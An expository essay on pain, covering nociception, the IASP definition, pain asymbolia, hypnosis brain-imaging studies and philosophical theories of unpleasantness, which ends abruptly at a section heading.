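# Pain and suffering: what they are, and which of them the brain learns from

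## Nociception, pain, unpleasantness and suffering

Pain is an unpleasant bodily experience that injury normally causes. It makes people and animals pull away from whatever is hurting them, guard the injured part while it heals, and avoid the same danger later. It has a sensory side (where it is, how strong it is, whether it burns or stabs) and an affective side (how bad it feels). Most writers treat suffering as a separate, bad state of the whole person, which pain may or may not cause.

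In everyday life, nociception, pain, unpleasantness and suffering usually occur together, so people rarely need to distinguish them. The distinction matters when we ask which of them the brain learns from. A cook who grabs a pan handle straight out of the oven will reach for a cloth next time. The signals from the damaged skin could have taught her that, or how bad the burn felt, or the miserable night that followed.

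### What happens to a burnt hand

The earliest event is nociception, the nervous system's detection and signalling of actual or threatened tissue damage. Heat excites specialised nerve endings in the cook's palm, and her hand jerks away. This can happen without her feeling anything, because the withdrawal reflex runs through the spinal cord. Casey (1969) pointed out in *Toward a Neurophysiology of Pain* that animals still show this reflex when their spinal cord no longer connects with the brain.

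People can also be seriously injured without feeling pain. Melzack and Wall (1965), in *Pain Mechanisms*, cited soldiers wounded at Anzio in the Second World War who "entirely denied pain" from extensive wounds. It is reasonable to infer from the size of the wounds that damage signals were still reaching the spinal cord, but nobody recorded from the soldiers' nerves to confirm it.

Pain is the felt experience that nociception normally causes. The cook feels a strong, burning pain across her palm and first two fingers. The pain's location, quality and intensity make up its sensory component. Its affective component, or unpleasantness, is how bad it feels, which is distinct from its intensity. The pain of a hard massage can be intense but hardly unpleasant, while a faint toothache can be very unpleasant.

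Brain damage sometimes separates the two much more sharply. Casey listed patients with frontal lobotomies, with lesions in the middle of the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain), and with pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people report pain that does not bother them. Such patients may still recognise a pinprick as sharp, judge which of two stimuli is stronger, and point to the spot, but they lack the bad feeling and the strong urge to get away.

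Suppose the cook has no such damage. She holds her hand under the cold tap, swears, and is back at the stove in ten minutes. The pain was unpleasant, but few people would say that she suffered. Now suppose she lies awake with the hand throbbing, sure that it will not heal properly and that she will lose her job. The pain may be no more intense than it was at the tap. Price (2000), in *Psychological and neural mechanisms of the affective dimension of pain*, called emotions about what a pain implies for the future "secondary affect". He placed them after intensity and immediate unpleasantness in a sequence where each stage contributes to the next.

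Suffering is a negative affective state of the person or animal as a whole. Pain often causes it, but so do grief and fear, even without bodily injury. Accounts differ on what suffering adds to unpleasantness.

### From the skin to the brain

Nociceptors are nerve endings that respond to damaging heat, pressure or chemicals. Their signals travel to the spinal cord along two kinds of thin fibre. A-delta fibres have a light insulating sheath and conduct at about 5 to 30 metres a second, while C fibres have no sheath and conduct at about 0.5 to 2 metres a second. A signal from the hand has to travel about a metre to reach the spinal cord, which takes up to a fifth of a second along A-delta fibres and between half a second and two seconds along C fibres. This is why a burn often feels like a sharp jab followed by a duller burning.

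The spinal cord changes the signals from the skin before sending them on. Melzack and Wall proposed that cells there act as a gate, so that activity in the thick fibres that carry touch, or signals coming down from the brain, can reduce what the thin fibres pass on.

The signal travels up to the brain by several routes. Willis and Westlund describe six in a review of the anatomy, but arguments about pain mostly rely on a simpler division into two. One route runs through the outer part of the thalamus to the somatosensory cortex, the strip of brain surface that maps the body, and carries precise information about where and when a stimulus occurs. The other runs nearer the midline, through the brainstem and the inner thalamus, to the limbic system, a ring of structures involved in emotion and drive. Casey observed that this second route carries hardly any fine spatial detail, that electrical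 stimulation along it makes animals behave as if something were hurting them, and that damage to parts of it reduces their response to harmful stimuli.

The routes that produce the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness are connected. Price described a further path from the somatosensory cortex to the limbic areas, so the affective side of pain draws both on direct signals from the spinal cord and on the brain's finished estimate of what is happening and where.

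### The official definition

The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), the field's main professional body, defined pain in 1979 and revised the definition in 2020. It now defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with ...". In an accompanying note, IASP states that "Pain and nociception are different phenomena" and that pain cannot be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone.

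Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, explain why the definition was revised. The old text ended "or described in terms of such damage", and critics complained that this excluded newborns, people who cannot speak, and animals. Aydede (2019), in *Does the IASP definition of pain need updating?*, thought this complaint was a logical mistake. The two halves of the definition were joined by "or", so a dog with a burnt paw qualified under the first half without describing anything. He still wanted "described" removed, because the original drafters had meant that an experience with no visible injury counts as pain if it feels like the pain of an injury. The 2020 wording roughly expresses this idea.

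In 2019 the task force published a draft definition of pain that replaced "unpleasant" with "aversive", arguing that the new term suited animals better. The draft received 808 responses from 46 countries, with 41.7% of respondents satisfied and 41.5% dissatisfied. People found "aversive" obscure and hard to translate, and some noted that athletes do not always avoid pain. Raja and colleagues explain that "unpleasant" refers to the negative feeling, while "aversive" refers to a negative feeling that changes motivation. They went back to "unpleasant", mainly because more people would understand it. This choice is also useful because it lets experiments test whether the bad feeling is what motivates behavior. If "aversive" had stayed, pain would have motivated by definition, and the answer would have depended partly on the wording.

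The definition also stipulates that every pain is unpleasant. In 1979 IASP wrote that experiences that resemble pain, such as pricking, but are not unpleasant "should not be called pain". The 2020 notes omit that sentence, but the definition keeps the word "unpleasant". By this definition, a patient with asymbolia who says that a pinprick is painful but that she does not mind it is wrong about her own pain. According to another of the six notes, a person's report of pain "should be respected", which is weaker than believing it (the 2019 draft had "accepted as such and respected"). Aydede discusses the opposite difficulty, which the neurologist Howard Fields described in people with nerve injuries. They have a thoroughly unpleasant sensation in the body but often say that it isn't pain.

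Researchers dispute whether pain can occur without nociception. The usual examples are phantom pain in an amputated limb and conditions such as fibromyalgia, where doctors find no tissue damage or nerve disease that would explain the pain. Even when there is damage, it can correspond poorly to pain. Raja and colleagues mention arthritic knees, where scan findings often don't match what patients report. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner nevertheless argue in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition* that nociception is necessary but not sufficient for pain, citing their own review, which found no convincing case of pain without nociception.

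Their argument that pain requires nociception relies partly on IASP's 1979 remark that pain "most often" has a physical cause, which doesn't show that it always has one. They also widen the term "nociception" to cover any activation of the apparatus that can respond to harmful stimuli, even when no harmful stimulus is present. Phantom limb pain may well involve nociception in this sense, but this sense is broader than the signalling of damage. They agree with IASP that nociception is not sufficient for pain.

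### Three dimensions, two scales

In the middle of the twentieth century, most physiologists regarded the badness of pain as a reaction that came a moment after the pain and arose in a different part of the brain. Casey (2023), in *The introduction and current status of the multidimensional model of pain neurobiology*, recalls a 1966 symposium on the skin senses, with 45 investigators and 29 chapters, in which the studies of pain did not treat its affective side as a main variable. The exception was the chapter he wrote with the psychologist Ronald Melzack, published in the proceedings in 1968. As Melzack later summarised it, they proposed that pain has sensory-discriminative, motivational-affective and cognitive-evaluative dimensions.

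The sensory dimension covers the pain's place, timing, quality and strength. The affective dimension covers its unpleasantness and the urge to make it stop. The evaluative dimension covers what the person believes, expects and attends to, and it can alter the other two. The soldiers at Anzio are one example, and an experiment by Pavlov that Casey cites is another. Dogs that regularly received food after a harmful stimulus to one limb stopped showing pain responses to it, but the same stimulus to another limb still produced them. Something about the meaning of the stimulus to the first limb had changed, and Casey reasons that the brain must have identified the limb quickly enough to damp down the slower signals that followed.

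The scheme's label "motivational-affective" combines how bad a pain feels with how strongly it drives behaviour, as though these were a single quantity. Casey went further and wrote that strong stimuli can hardly count as painful if they fail to evoke aversive behaviour or lack affective quality. The feeling and the drive usually occur together, but a theory about whether the first produces the second must distinguish them from the start.

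Researchers measure the first two dimensions by asking people to rate each separately. Intensity is like how loud a neighbour's music is, and unpleasantness is like how much you mind it. In *Pain and the emotional brain*, Stankewitz, Mayr and colleagues (2023) applied painful cold to the back of the left hand of 20 healthy volunteers, 48 times each for 40 seconds at a time. After every trial, the volunteers rated intensity and unpleasantness on scales from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The averages were close, at 34 for intensity and 31 for unpleasantness. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.86, so each accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the other. The two ratings still differed on 75% of trials, with intensity sometimes higher and sometimes lower than unpleasantness.

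That last figure makes the difference seem larger than it is, since a gap of a single step counts and small gaps were more common than large ones. The top of the scale was also defined as the most pain the person was willing to tolerate, which is an odd anchor for pure intensity and may have pushed the ratings together. Healthy people with a cold hand can therefore distinguish intensity from unpleasantness, but only somewhat. An experiment that aims to show learning following one and not the other needs a way to separate them further, or it will mostly measure both at once. Casey now describes the sensory and affective sides of pain as normally fused into one percept, with near-complete separation only in rare clinical cases.

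### Other uses of the same words

Ordinary English uses "pain" and "suffer" much more loosely. People speak of the pain of a divorce, and say they "suffered" a burn that they hardly noticed. "Pain" comes from the Anglo-French *peine*, which already meant both pain and suffering, and which came from the Latin word for a penalty.

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded classical utilitarianism, used "pain" for almost anything unpleasant. His list of pains in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) includes disappointment, regret and a bad reputation alongside the pains of the senses. A Benthamite who says that pain is bad therefore means all unpleasantness and suffering, whether or not nociceptors are involved.

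Medicine, by contrast, now tries to reserve the word "pain" for the bodily experience. Cohen and colleagues define pain-related suffering as a severely negative response to a perceived threat to one's integrity as a self and one's identity as a person. They want clinicians to treat suffering as a separate problem, because it may contribute more than pain does to a patient's distress and disability. By this definition, the cook is suffering when she lies awake at three in the morning, even if her hand hurts less than it did at the tap.

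Bentham also called pain and pleasure mankind's "two sovereign masters", meaning that they determine both what people do and what they ought to do. The claim examined here is a narrower version of the first idea, namely that when a person or an animal learns from a painful event, the resulting motivation depends on how bad the event felt rather than on how strongly the nociceptors fired. But "how bad it felt" may refer to the unpleasantness of the burn or to the suffering of the person whose hand was burned. These are separate claims, and the one about unpleasantness could be true even if the one about suffering is false.

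## Pain that does not bother the person who has it

Healthy volunteers can only partly distinguish a pain's intensity from its unpleasantness, so the case that the two are separate has long relied on patients with brain damage who feel pain but are not bothered by it. Doctors have described very few such patients, and most of them had several other problems.

### Pain asymbolia

In 1928 the Viennese psychiatrists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a patient who seemed to feel pain but was indifferent to it, and named the condition pain asymbolia. Neurologists of the time used "asymbolia" for patients who could still hear a word or see an object but no longer connected it with its meaning, and Schilder and Stengel thought something similar had happened to their patient's pain. In *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*, Klein and Duval (2023) quote a later neurologist who wrote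 that such patients can feel pain and discuss it, although it "is not of any biological importance to them".

The patient later died, and Schilder published the autopsy in 1950. The main lesion ran from the upper temporal lobe into the lower parietal lobe, with a smaller one in the frontal lobe. Schilder blamed the parietal damage. Klein and Duval point out that the damaged areas lie over the insula, a region of cortex folded beneath the side of the brain. They argue that a lesion this large may well have reached the insula or its connections.

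The insula became the main candidate for the site of the damage after *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) described six more patients. Four had damage to the left hemisphere and two to the right. The lesions varied in extent, but all of them included the insula. Berthier and colleagues suggested that damage there cuts the connections between the sensory cortex and the limbic system, so that patients still feel the sensation but it doesn't matter to them. The patients commonly also had weakness down one side that soon cleared up, sensory loss, neglect of one side of space, and a disturbed sense of how their own bodies were laid out. With only six patients and so many other problems, it is hard to know which problem the indifference is linked to.

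*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a patient who was still emotionally aware of pain despite damage on both sides of the brain to the insula, the amygdala and the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a limbic region on the inner surface of each hemisphere. If the disconnection were a full explanation, someone whose insula and limbic cortex were largely destroyed should not find pain unpleasant, and this patient came close to having that much damage. Berthier may have described his patients accurately, but the insula and the ACC cannot be the only places where unpleasantness arises, at least in a brain that may have had time to adapt.

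### What asymbolia patients have lost

The philosopher Nikola Grahek introduced asymbolia to other philosophers in his book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*. On his account, a normal pain combines a sensory part with an affective part that motivates, and damage to the rear of the insula stops the limbic signal from joining the sensory one. The patient still has a sensation that represents something like tissue damage, and recognises it as pain, but it is neither unpleasant nor motivating. A cook with this condition would feel burning across her palm and keep holding the pan.

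Colin Klein thinks that people with pain asymbolia still feel normal pain but have lost the capacity to care about their bodies. He treats pain as a command, such as an order not to put weight on a stubbed toe. Asymbolics receive the order but ignore it because they lack this capacity. His best evidence is that they ignore other dangers too. Schilder wrote in 1950 that such patients did not react to threatening gestures, dangerous situations or loud noises, and he thought one could even speak of an "asymbolia for danger". Other reports mention patients ignoring oncoming trucks.

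Another philosopher, David Bain, combines parts of both views. He agrees with Klein that the patients no longer care about their bodies, but he thinks this changes the pain itself. In his view, an ordinary pain represents the state of the body as bad for you, and a pain that stops doing this is no longer unpleasant.

If Grahek or Bain is right, people with asymbolia have the sensory component of pain without the unpleasantness, which is evidence that the two are separable. If Klein is right, asymbolia mainly shows that a person can have a pain and not act on it, and the case for two separable components needs other evidence.

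Another possibility is that asymbolics feel little or no pain. Klein and Duval mention recent work by Park and Coninx, who think that others have exaggerated the details of the condition. A patient who feels no pain will often react to a pinprick in the same way as one who feels pain but does not mind it. Summaries of the condition are also inconsistent on this point. Hofbauer (2002), in *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Pain Perception and Its Alteration by Conscious State*, writes that pain sensations in asymbolia appear to be normal, and in the next sentence that the patients do not realise that a stimulus is painful.

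Anatomy gives this doubt some support. Among the 20 patients in *Sensory syndromes in parietal stroke* (1993), those with impaired touch, pain, temperature and vibration all had strokes involving the rear of the insula and the cortex next to it. So damage to the region doctors associate with asymbolia can also dull pain directly. But damage to one hemisphere dulls sensation mainly on the opposite side of the body, so a patient who ignores pinpricks on both sides has probably lost something other than sensation.

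| Position | What has changed | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Grahek | The pain has lost its affective part | A patient who ignores pinpricks but jumps at a loud noise and steps out of the way of a truck |
| Klein | The patient no longer cares about the body; the pain is intact | Indifference to every kind of bodily threat, in patients whose lesions differ |
| Bain | The loss of care has stopped the pain from representing anything as bad | The same broad indifference, in patients who rate the pain as intense but not at all unpleasant |
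| Doubters | The patient feels little or no pain | Failure to tell painful stimuli from harmless ones, mainly on the side opposite the lesion |

The observations so far tend to support Klein and Bain, since Schilder's patients ignored more than pain. But a stroke damages whatever the blocked artery supplied, so a patient can lose two unrelated abilities because they depend on neighbouring parts of the brain. Neuropsychologists therefore give more weight to a patient who has lost one ability and kept another than to patients who have lost both. One asymbolic patient who ignored a pinprick but ducked a ball thrown at her head would be stronger evidence for Grahek than six who ignored both would be for Klein. Schilder himself still called the weak reaction to pain the outstanding feature of these cases, and a paper he co-wrote in 1936 appears to treat indifference to danger as a separate condition.

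Klein also connects asymbolia with depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from themselves. In 1928 the French psychiatrist Pierre Janet reported a patient who felt an urge to withdraw an arm but described "a pain that did not reach the soul". A patient in a 1907 paper said that being pricked felt as if someone were pricking another person. If depersonalisation is the same condition as asymbolia, mild forms of asymbolia may be fairly common. One difficulty is that people with depersonalisation tend to look normal to others and complain that they have lost their feelings, whereas asymbolics are striking for their lack of reaction.

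### Surgery and morphine

Surgeons have produced a similar indifference on purpose, either by cutting connections of the frontal lobes (frontal lobotomy) or by damaging the ACC or the fibres beneath it (cingulotomy). Foltz and White used cingulotomy against severe pain in the 1960s. Patients typically said afterwards that the pain was still there but no longer bothered them. Hofbauer cites Foltz and White, along with later work, as evidence that cingulotomy reduces emotional responses to pain.

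The operations sometimes changed the sensation of pain too. Hofbauer also cites one report that ratings of the intensity of painful heat changed after a cingulotomy, and another that they changed after surgery that disrupted signals from the thalamus to the frontal lobe. Lobotomy often left people apathetic about nearly everything, so we can't learn much about pain from their indifference to it.

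Philosophers used to take their examples from patients on morphine. Some patients given a large dose say that they still have the pain but no longer care about it. Klein and Duval think that Grahek was wise to base the argument on asymbolia instead, since "powerful opiates and introspective accuracy are notoriously hard to combine". A patient who says that the pain is as strong as ever is comparing it, while drugged, with her memory of the pain before the injection. Morphine also reduces the signals that the spinal cord sends to the brain, so the pain may well have become less intense without her noticing, which makes her claim that it is just as strong harder to believe than her claim that she doesn't mind it.

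### Unpleasantness that the patient cannot locate

Even if people with asymbolia feel pain without unpleasantness, the sensation and the unpleasantness might not be separate components. A single process could produce both, with unpleasantness the first to be lost when any part of that process is damaged. A patient who lost the sensation but still felt the unpleasantness would be evidence against this.

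*Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* (Ploner et al., 1999) describes a 57-year-old man whose stroke had damaged the primary and secondary somatosensory cortex (S1 and S2) on the right side of his brain. Ploner's team applied pulses of laser heat to his skin and asked him to lift the index finger of the other hand as soon as he felt anything. When the laser hit the affected arm, he felt no clear pain, but he reported an unpleasant feeling that he could not locate or properly describe.

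Together with asymbolia, this case forms what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, in which each of two abilities can be lost while the other remains. But this is only one patient, and a vague bad feeling with no burning, stabbing or clear location is arguably not a pain. If so, the man had lost his pain altogether and kept a bad feeling that normally comes with it. That would still mean the bad feeling can occur without the sensory component, which is what matters for a theory of learning.

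*Hyperalgesia with reduced laser evoked potentials in neuropathic pain* describes two patients who partly resemble Ploner's patient. Both found laser heat unusually unpleasant and had trouble saying where it was, and their brains' electrical response to it was weaker and later than normal. Unlike him, they felt pain, and more of it than usual. One had a lesion that cut off input to the sensory cortex, but the other had a peripheral nerve injury, so this pattern can occur without damage to the cortex.

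Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues (2020), in *Pain behavior without pain sensation*, describe four people with epilepsy whose seizures made them act as if they were in pain, although they reported none. If someone can wince without feeling pain, then a failure to wince is weak evidence about what a person feels, so conclusions about asymbolia have to rest mostly on what patients say they feel.

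### Hypnosis in the brain scanner

Studying healthy volunteers avoids most of these problems, if an experimenter can change how unpleasant a pain is without changing its intensity. In *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex*, Rainville and colleagues (1997) tried to do this by applying painful heat to hypnotised volunteers and giving them suggestions meant to change how unpleasant it felt. Ratings of unpleasantness changed without a matching change in ratings of intensity.

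The team measured blood flow in the brain with positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer. Pain produced more activity in the ACC after suggestions of greater unpleasantness than after suggestions of less, and this activity correlated with the volunteers' unpleasantness ratings. Activity in S1 did not change significantly and did not correlate with the ratings. Stankewitz and colleagues complain that the paper gives no sample size.

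In a companion experiment, reported in *Cortical representation of the sensory dimension of pain*, Hofbauer and colleagues (2001) used suggestions about the pain's intensity. They chose ten of 22 volunteers for their ability to change how strong a pain felt. In each scan, the volunteer held the left hand for a minute in warm water (35°C) or painfully hot water (46 to 47.5°C). Each volunteer had four scans while alert, four under hypnosis without any suggestion about pain, and four with suggestions that the pain would feel stronger or weaker.

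Hypnosis alone did not change the ratings, but the suggestions did. They mentioned only the strength of the pain, yet the unpleasantness ratings changed too. The team then compared the "stronger" scans with the "weaker" ones, using a significance threshold of 2.5 for the test statistic. The difference was significant in S1 (2.91), but fell just short in S2 (2.28) and well short in the ACC (1.43).

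Hofbauer presents the pair of experiments as a double dissociation, with unpleasantness tied to the ACC and intensity to S1. The two results are more persuasive together than either is alone, but a significant change in one region and a non-significant change in another don't show that the regions responded differently. The two experiments also used different groups of people, both small. Imaging studies have also given conflicting results on whether pain activates S1 at all, as Bushnell, Duncan and colleagues (1999) note in *Pain perception*.

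The companion experiment gives a more specific reason to doubt that ACC activity is simply the brain's measure of unpleasantness. The volunteers' unpleasantness ratings changed significantly, but their ACC activity did not. Hofbauer proposes that the ACC matters most when unpleasantness depends on what a pain means to the person, and that other areas contribute when unpleasantness merely follows intensity. That may be right, but ten people may also have been too few to reveal a real effect.

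Suggestions about unpleasantness could change it while leaving intensity roughly the same, but suggestions about intensity also changed unpleasantness. This asymmetry appears in the ratings and does not depend on the scans. Rainville and colleagues, in *Dissociation of sensory and affective dimensions of pain using hypnotic modulation*, found that the component that changed depended on the wording of the suggestion, not on hypnosis itself. In each experiment, the more hypnotisable people changed their ratings of the targeted component more. The team explains the asymmetry by a sequence of stages, like the one Price proposed, in which intensity feeds into unpleasantness.

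The change in blood flow in the anterior cingulate cortex makes it less likely that hypnotisable volunteers were only giving the ratings they thought the experimenter wanted, because blood flow there is hard to control deliberately. But the volunteers could have been thinking hard about the suggestion, which would also change their brain activity.

In later experiments, the effects of hypnosis have been less selective. *Hypnoanalgesia and the study of pain experience* (Lanfranco, Canales-Johnson and Huepe, 2014) reviews a PET study in which hypnosis reduced both the sensation and the unpleasantness of pain. It also reviews a study of the brain's electrical responses in which suggestions altered both, especially in highly hypnotisable people. In the second study, the early sensory responses did not change significantly, but later ones did.

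De Pascalis (2026), in *Toward a Predictive Coding Account of Hypnotic Hypoalgesia*, finds the same pattern across the literature, with hypnosis mostly altering responses that peak around 200 milliseconds or more after a painful stimulus. He links these responses to how the brain evaluates the stimulus, but accepts that suggestions can target either component. He describes the results as partly mixed and did not formally grade the quality of the studies. Their quality is a concern because Miltner, Franz and Naumann (2024), in *Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain*, criticise the older electrical studies of hypnosis for small samples and missing control groups. The timing suggests that hypnosis affects the brain's evaluation of a painful signal more than its first registration of the signal. It does not show whether hypnosis changes unpleasantness or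 intensity, because a person's judgement of how strong a pain is could also form late.

### Which rating the brain follows

In the companion hypnosis experiment, intensity and unpleasantness ratings had a correlation of 0.81, nearly as high as Stankewitz and colleagues found with painful cold and no hypnosis. Correlations this high partly reflect what experimenters choose to vary. Hotter water makes pain both more intense and more unpleasant, so the two ratings will correlate closely even if they measure quite different things.

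Stankewitz and colleagues used the small disagreements between the two ratings to test which one better matched the brain activity recorded during the same trial. In three of the four blocks, the volunteers also tried to reduce the pain by shifting their attention, imagining something or reinterpreting the sensation.

Brain activity was more closely related to unpleasantness than to intensity in every region where the two ratings differed. In regions that became more active during pain, including the insula and parts of the frontal lobes, activity rose more steeply with unpleasantness. In regions that became less active, it fell more steeply with unpleasantness. One of these regions was in the postcentral gyrus, the fold that contains S1, where the hypnosis experiments would suggest a closer relationship with intensity.

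This result appears to support the idea that brain activity is more closely related to how bad a pain is than to how strong it is, but it could also arise because the unpleasantness ratings varied more, with a standard deviation of 17 points against 14 for intensity. The statistical model predicted the ratings from brain activity, so a measure that varies by a fifth more will tend to give slopes about a fifth steeper, even if it is no more closely related to brain activity. Stankewitz and colleagues do not describe rescaling the ratings to allow for this. They found a uniform advantage for unpleasantness across the whole brain, which is roughly what this artefact would produce, but also what they would have found if their interpretation were correct.

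They describe the difference as one of degree and say that, because the ratings are so highly correlated, they cannot assume separate processes for intensity and unpleasantness. Their results therefore fit poorly with a simple map that puts intensity in S1 and unpleasantness in the ACC. But the results are compatible with the two being different aspects of the experience, because one network can carry information about both.

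Ordinary life probably separates the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness more than chilling someone's hand in a scanner does. Hofbauer gives the example of a heart attack and heartburn, which can feel similar in strength and quality, but one is terrifying and the other is a nuisance. Partial separation like this seems to be common. The evidence for complete separation comes from a handful of patients with asymbolia, a condition with at least four competing explanations, and one man who had an unpleasant feeling that he couldn't place. These cases make it likely that the two can separate completely, but we shouldn't expect to see this in a healthy person.

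An experiment on learning needs only a partial separation between how intense pain feels and how bad it feels. The experimenter has to keep the heat and its felt intensity constant, change how bad the pain feels, and see whether this changes how hard people work to avoid it next time.

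## What makes a pain unpleasant

Some philosophers think that an unpleasant pain is simply one that a person is motivated to get rid of. Suppose they are right, and people in such an experiment do work harder to avoid a pain that feels worse but no more intense. Part of that result was certain before the experiment began, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the unpleasantness motivated them.

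There are four main theories of what makes a pain unpleasant. The pain may contain a special bad feeling, the person may want it to stop, it may represent something as bad, or it may be a kind of command. Many of these philosophers want one account that also covers fear, nausea and grief. They call the pleasantness or unpleasantness of any experience its "valence".

### A bad feeling, or a wish for it to stop

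On the felt-quality view, unpleasantness is itself a feeling. The cook's burn feels hot, feels as if it is in her palm, and also has a bad feel that she would recognise in a toothache or a fright. The philosopher Ben Bramble defended a version of this view in 2013.

The usual objection to the view that unpleasantness is a shared feeling is that unpleasant experiences don't seem to have one in common. Fear of flying, for example, feels nothing like a toothache. Barlassina, in *Valence*, illustrates the same problem for pleasure by retelling a joke about people who claim to get the same pleasure from flowers as from orgasms.

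Barlassina thinks those who ridicule the felt-quality view may be wrong, for reasons that the philosopher Peter Carruthers had collected. A single brain network responds to many kinds of pleasant and unpleasant things, paracetamol dulls both physical pain and hurt feelings, and people can choose between different kinds of pleasure by comparing how pleasant they are. Defenders of the view can add that a feeling that always comes mixed with others would be hard to notice by itself. But the evidence Carruthers collected suggests only that unpleasant experiences have something in common, which could be an evaluation or a command as easily as a feeling.

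The felt-quality view also doesn't explain why a bad feeling should make anyone do anything. If badness is just a quality of experience, like the pitch of a note, a creature could feel it and not care. Defenders can accept this and say that evolution linked the feeling to avoidance. That reply is useful for a theory of learning, because the link between feeling and motivation can then be tested.

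On the desire view, the cook's burn is unpleasant because she wants it to stop. Chris Heathwood has defended a view like this. In another version, she wants the disturbance in her hand to stop, not her experience of it. On either version, a toothache and a fright can both be unpleasant without sharing a feeling, because people want to be rid of both. The best argument for the view is that it is hard to imagine an awful pain that someone has no wish at all to end. Mitchell, in *Towards Affective-Evaluativism*, admits that this is hard to imagine, but he rejects the desire view and thinks that unpleasantness normally causes the wish.

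His view of the order matches common sense. If asked why she wants the burning to stop, the cook will say that it's horribly unpleasant. On the desire view, this seems to mean only that she wants it to stop because she wants it to stop. A defender of that view can reply that we still learn something from her answer, namely that she dislikes the sensation for itself and not because it keeps her from working.

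Mitchell has two further objections. The first is that someone can feel averse to a repugnant speech without wanting the speaker to stop. This isn't very convincing, because a listener who wants the speech to go on usually has some other reason to hear it out. The second is that desires always motivate people to act, whereas some unusual people apparently have unpleasant pains that don't motivate them. He mentions sexual masochists as a controversial example.

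People also want many things without feeling bad. *Negative valence, felt unpleasantness, and animal welfare* gives the example of someone who prefers the house at 17°C but doesn't find 21°C unpleasant. In another example, Ali and Beckett both want to leave a party, Ali because she wants to read her book and Beckett because he feels anxious. A pill for anxiety might satisfy Beckett, but it wouldn't help Ali. Defenders of the desire view therefore count only desires about a present sensation for its own sake.

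### Pain as an evaluation

Evaluativists, including Bain, think an unpleasant pain represents a condition of the body as bad for the person. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, extends this view to every pleasant or unpleasant state, and takes "bad" to mean bad for survival and reproduction. He doesn't think representing something as bad requires the concept of badness. He compares it to our rough sense of number, which lets people and many animals see that one pile of fruit is bigger than another without counting.

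Evaluativism is attractive mainly because it gives unpleasantness an obvious use. An animal deciding whether to walk on an injured leg needs to know how bad the injury is, and it would learn this from the pain's unpleasantness.

Barlassina's hot pepper example is one of the harder cases for evaluativists. Your mouth burns after you eat a hot pepper, and you gulp milk even though you know the pepper has done no damage. Barlassina argues that if the unpleasantness were a report of damage, knowing the report was false should have stopped you from acting on it.

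Evaluativists reply that unpleasant pains are like perceptions, which can persist even when we know they are wrong. Two lines can still look unequal after we have measured them and found them equal. This explains why the pepper keeps hurting, but not why people drink milk to relieve the pain, since people who recognise an illusion normally stop acting on it. Mitchell's version of evaluativism allows a better reply. He thinks that pain presents a disturbance in the body rather than damage, and chilli does cause a disturbance in the mouth. The evaluativist then has to explain in what sense a harmless disturbance is bad.

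Painkillers raise a similar problem. Paracetamol can relieve the pain of a twisted ankle but doesn't heal the injury, so if the unpleasantness is information about the ankle, it seems odd to want to get rid of that information. Carruthers's treatment of other cases suggests an answer. He thinks that people evaluate their own states as well as the world, so being in pain can itself seem bad. This is plausible, but it requires an evaluation of the pain in addition to the evaluation of the ankle.

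Mitchell thinks "bad" is too coarse a description. The McGill Pain Questionnaire, a standard list of words for describing pain, includes "annoying", "miserable" and "unbearable", but not "bad". He also thinks evaluation alone can't make a pain unpleasant. An asymbolic patient and a healthy person could feel the same stabbing behind the eye, and evaluativists have to explain why it seems bad only to the healthy person. Bain answers that the patient no longer cares about her body. Mitchell responds by citing people with damage to the right parietal lobe who deny that one of their hands is theirs, yet wince and complain when someone hurts it. If caring about a hand requires feeling that it is yours, their pain shouldn't be unpleasant on Bain's account.

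Mitchell's own theory adds a felt aversion, which is part of the pain and directs attention to the disturbance. He attributes the lack of this aversion in people with pain asymbolia to a damaged network of beliefs, habits and know-how about pain, but this explanation is too vague to account for much in any particular patient.

Tom Cochrane also builds a response into the evaluation. According to his "failure theory", which he summarises in *Pain and pleasure*, a pain is unpleasant when an organism is trying to avoid some harm and the harm is still there. He proposes an equation:

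affect = response × object

Here "affect" is how unpleasant the pain is, "response" is how strongly the organism detects itself reacting, and "object" is how far it detects the harm to be present. Responses can be purely mental, such as making plans. If the reaction halves while the harm stays the same, the unpleasantness halves too. If either is zero, there is no unpleasantness. The equation is a hypothesis that Cochrane hopes experiments will confirm.

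### Pain as a command

Imperativists think an unpleasant pain is a command to do something. Colin Klein's theory is the best known, but it is mainly about what makes a sensation a pain. Carruthers reads Klein as having no theory of why pain is bad, while Mitchell reads him as saying that unpleasantness is a second command, about the first command.

Manolo Martínez thinks the command in an unpleasant pain is about the body, as in "less of this damage in the back!" Barlassina and Hayward argue in *More of me! Less of me!* that the command is about the experience itself. On their view, which they call reflexive imperativism, an unpleasant experience has the content "less of me!", where "me" means experiences of that type.

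Their theory explains why unpleasantness motivates and why taking painkillers makes sense, since the command is to have less of the experience. *Loopy regulations* (2019) points out that feelings often lead to actions that change those same feelings, as when the pleasure of a sip of coffee leads to another sip. It argues that no rival theory of the same general kind can explain this loop. That claim seems too strong, because an evaluativist who thinks that people appraise their own experiences can also explain the loop.

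Barlassina objects that hunger always urges people to find food but is only sometimes unpleasant, so a command about the world, such as to eat, can't be what makes it unpleasant. Cochrane objects that people can feel a strong command to get something they lack, and that such yearning is usually unpleasant, not pleasant. This is a problem for the view that a command such as "more of this apple!" makes an experience pleasant, but reflexive imperativists can say that yearning is unpleasant because its own command is "less of me!"

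It is less clear why we have such commands, since hunger, thirst and other urges can make an animal act without any command about its feelings. Barlassina raises this question himself and says he doesn't know the answer.

### Carruthers against the imperative view

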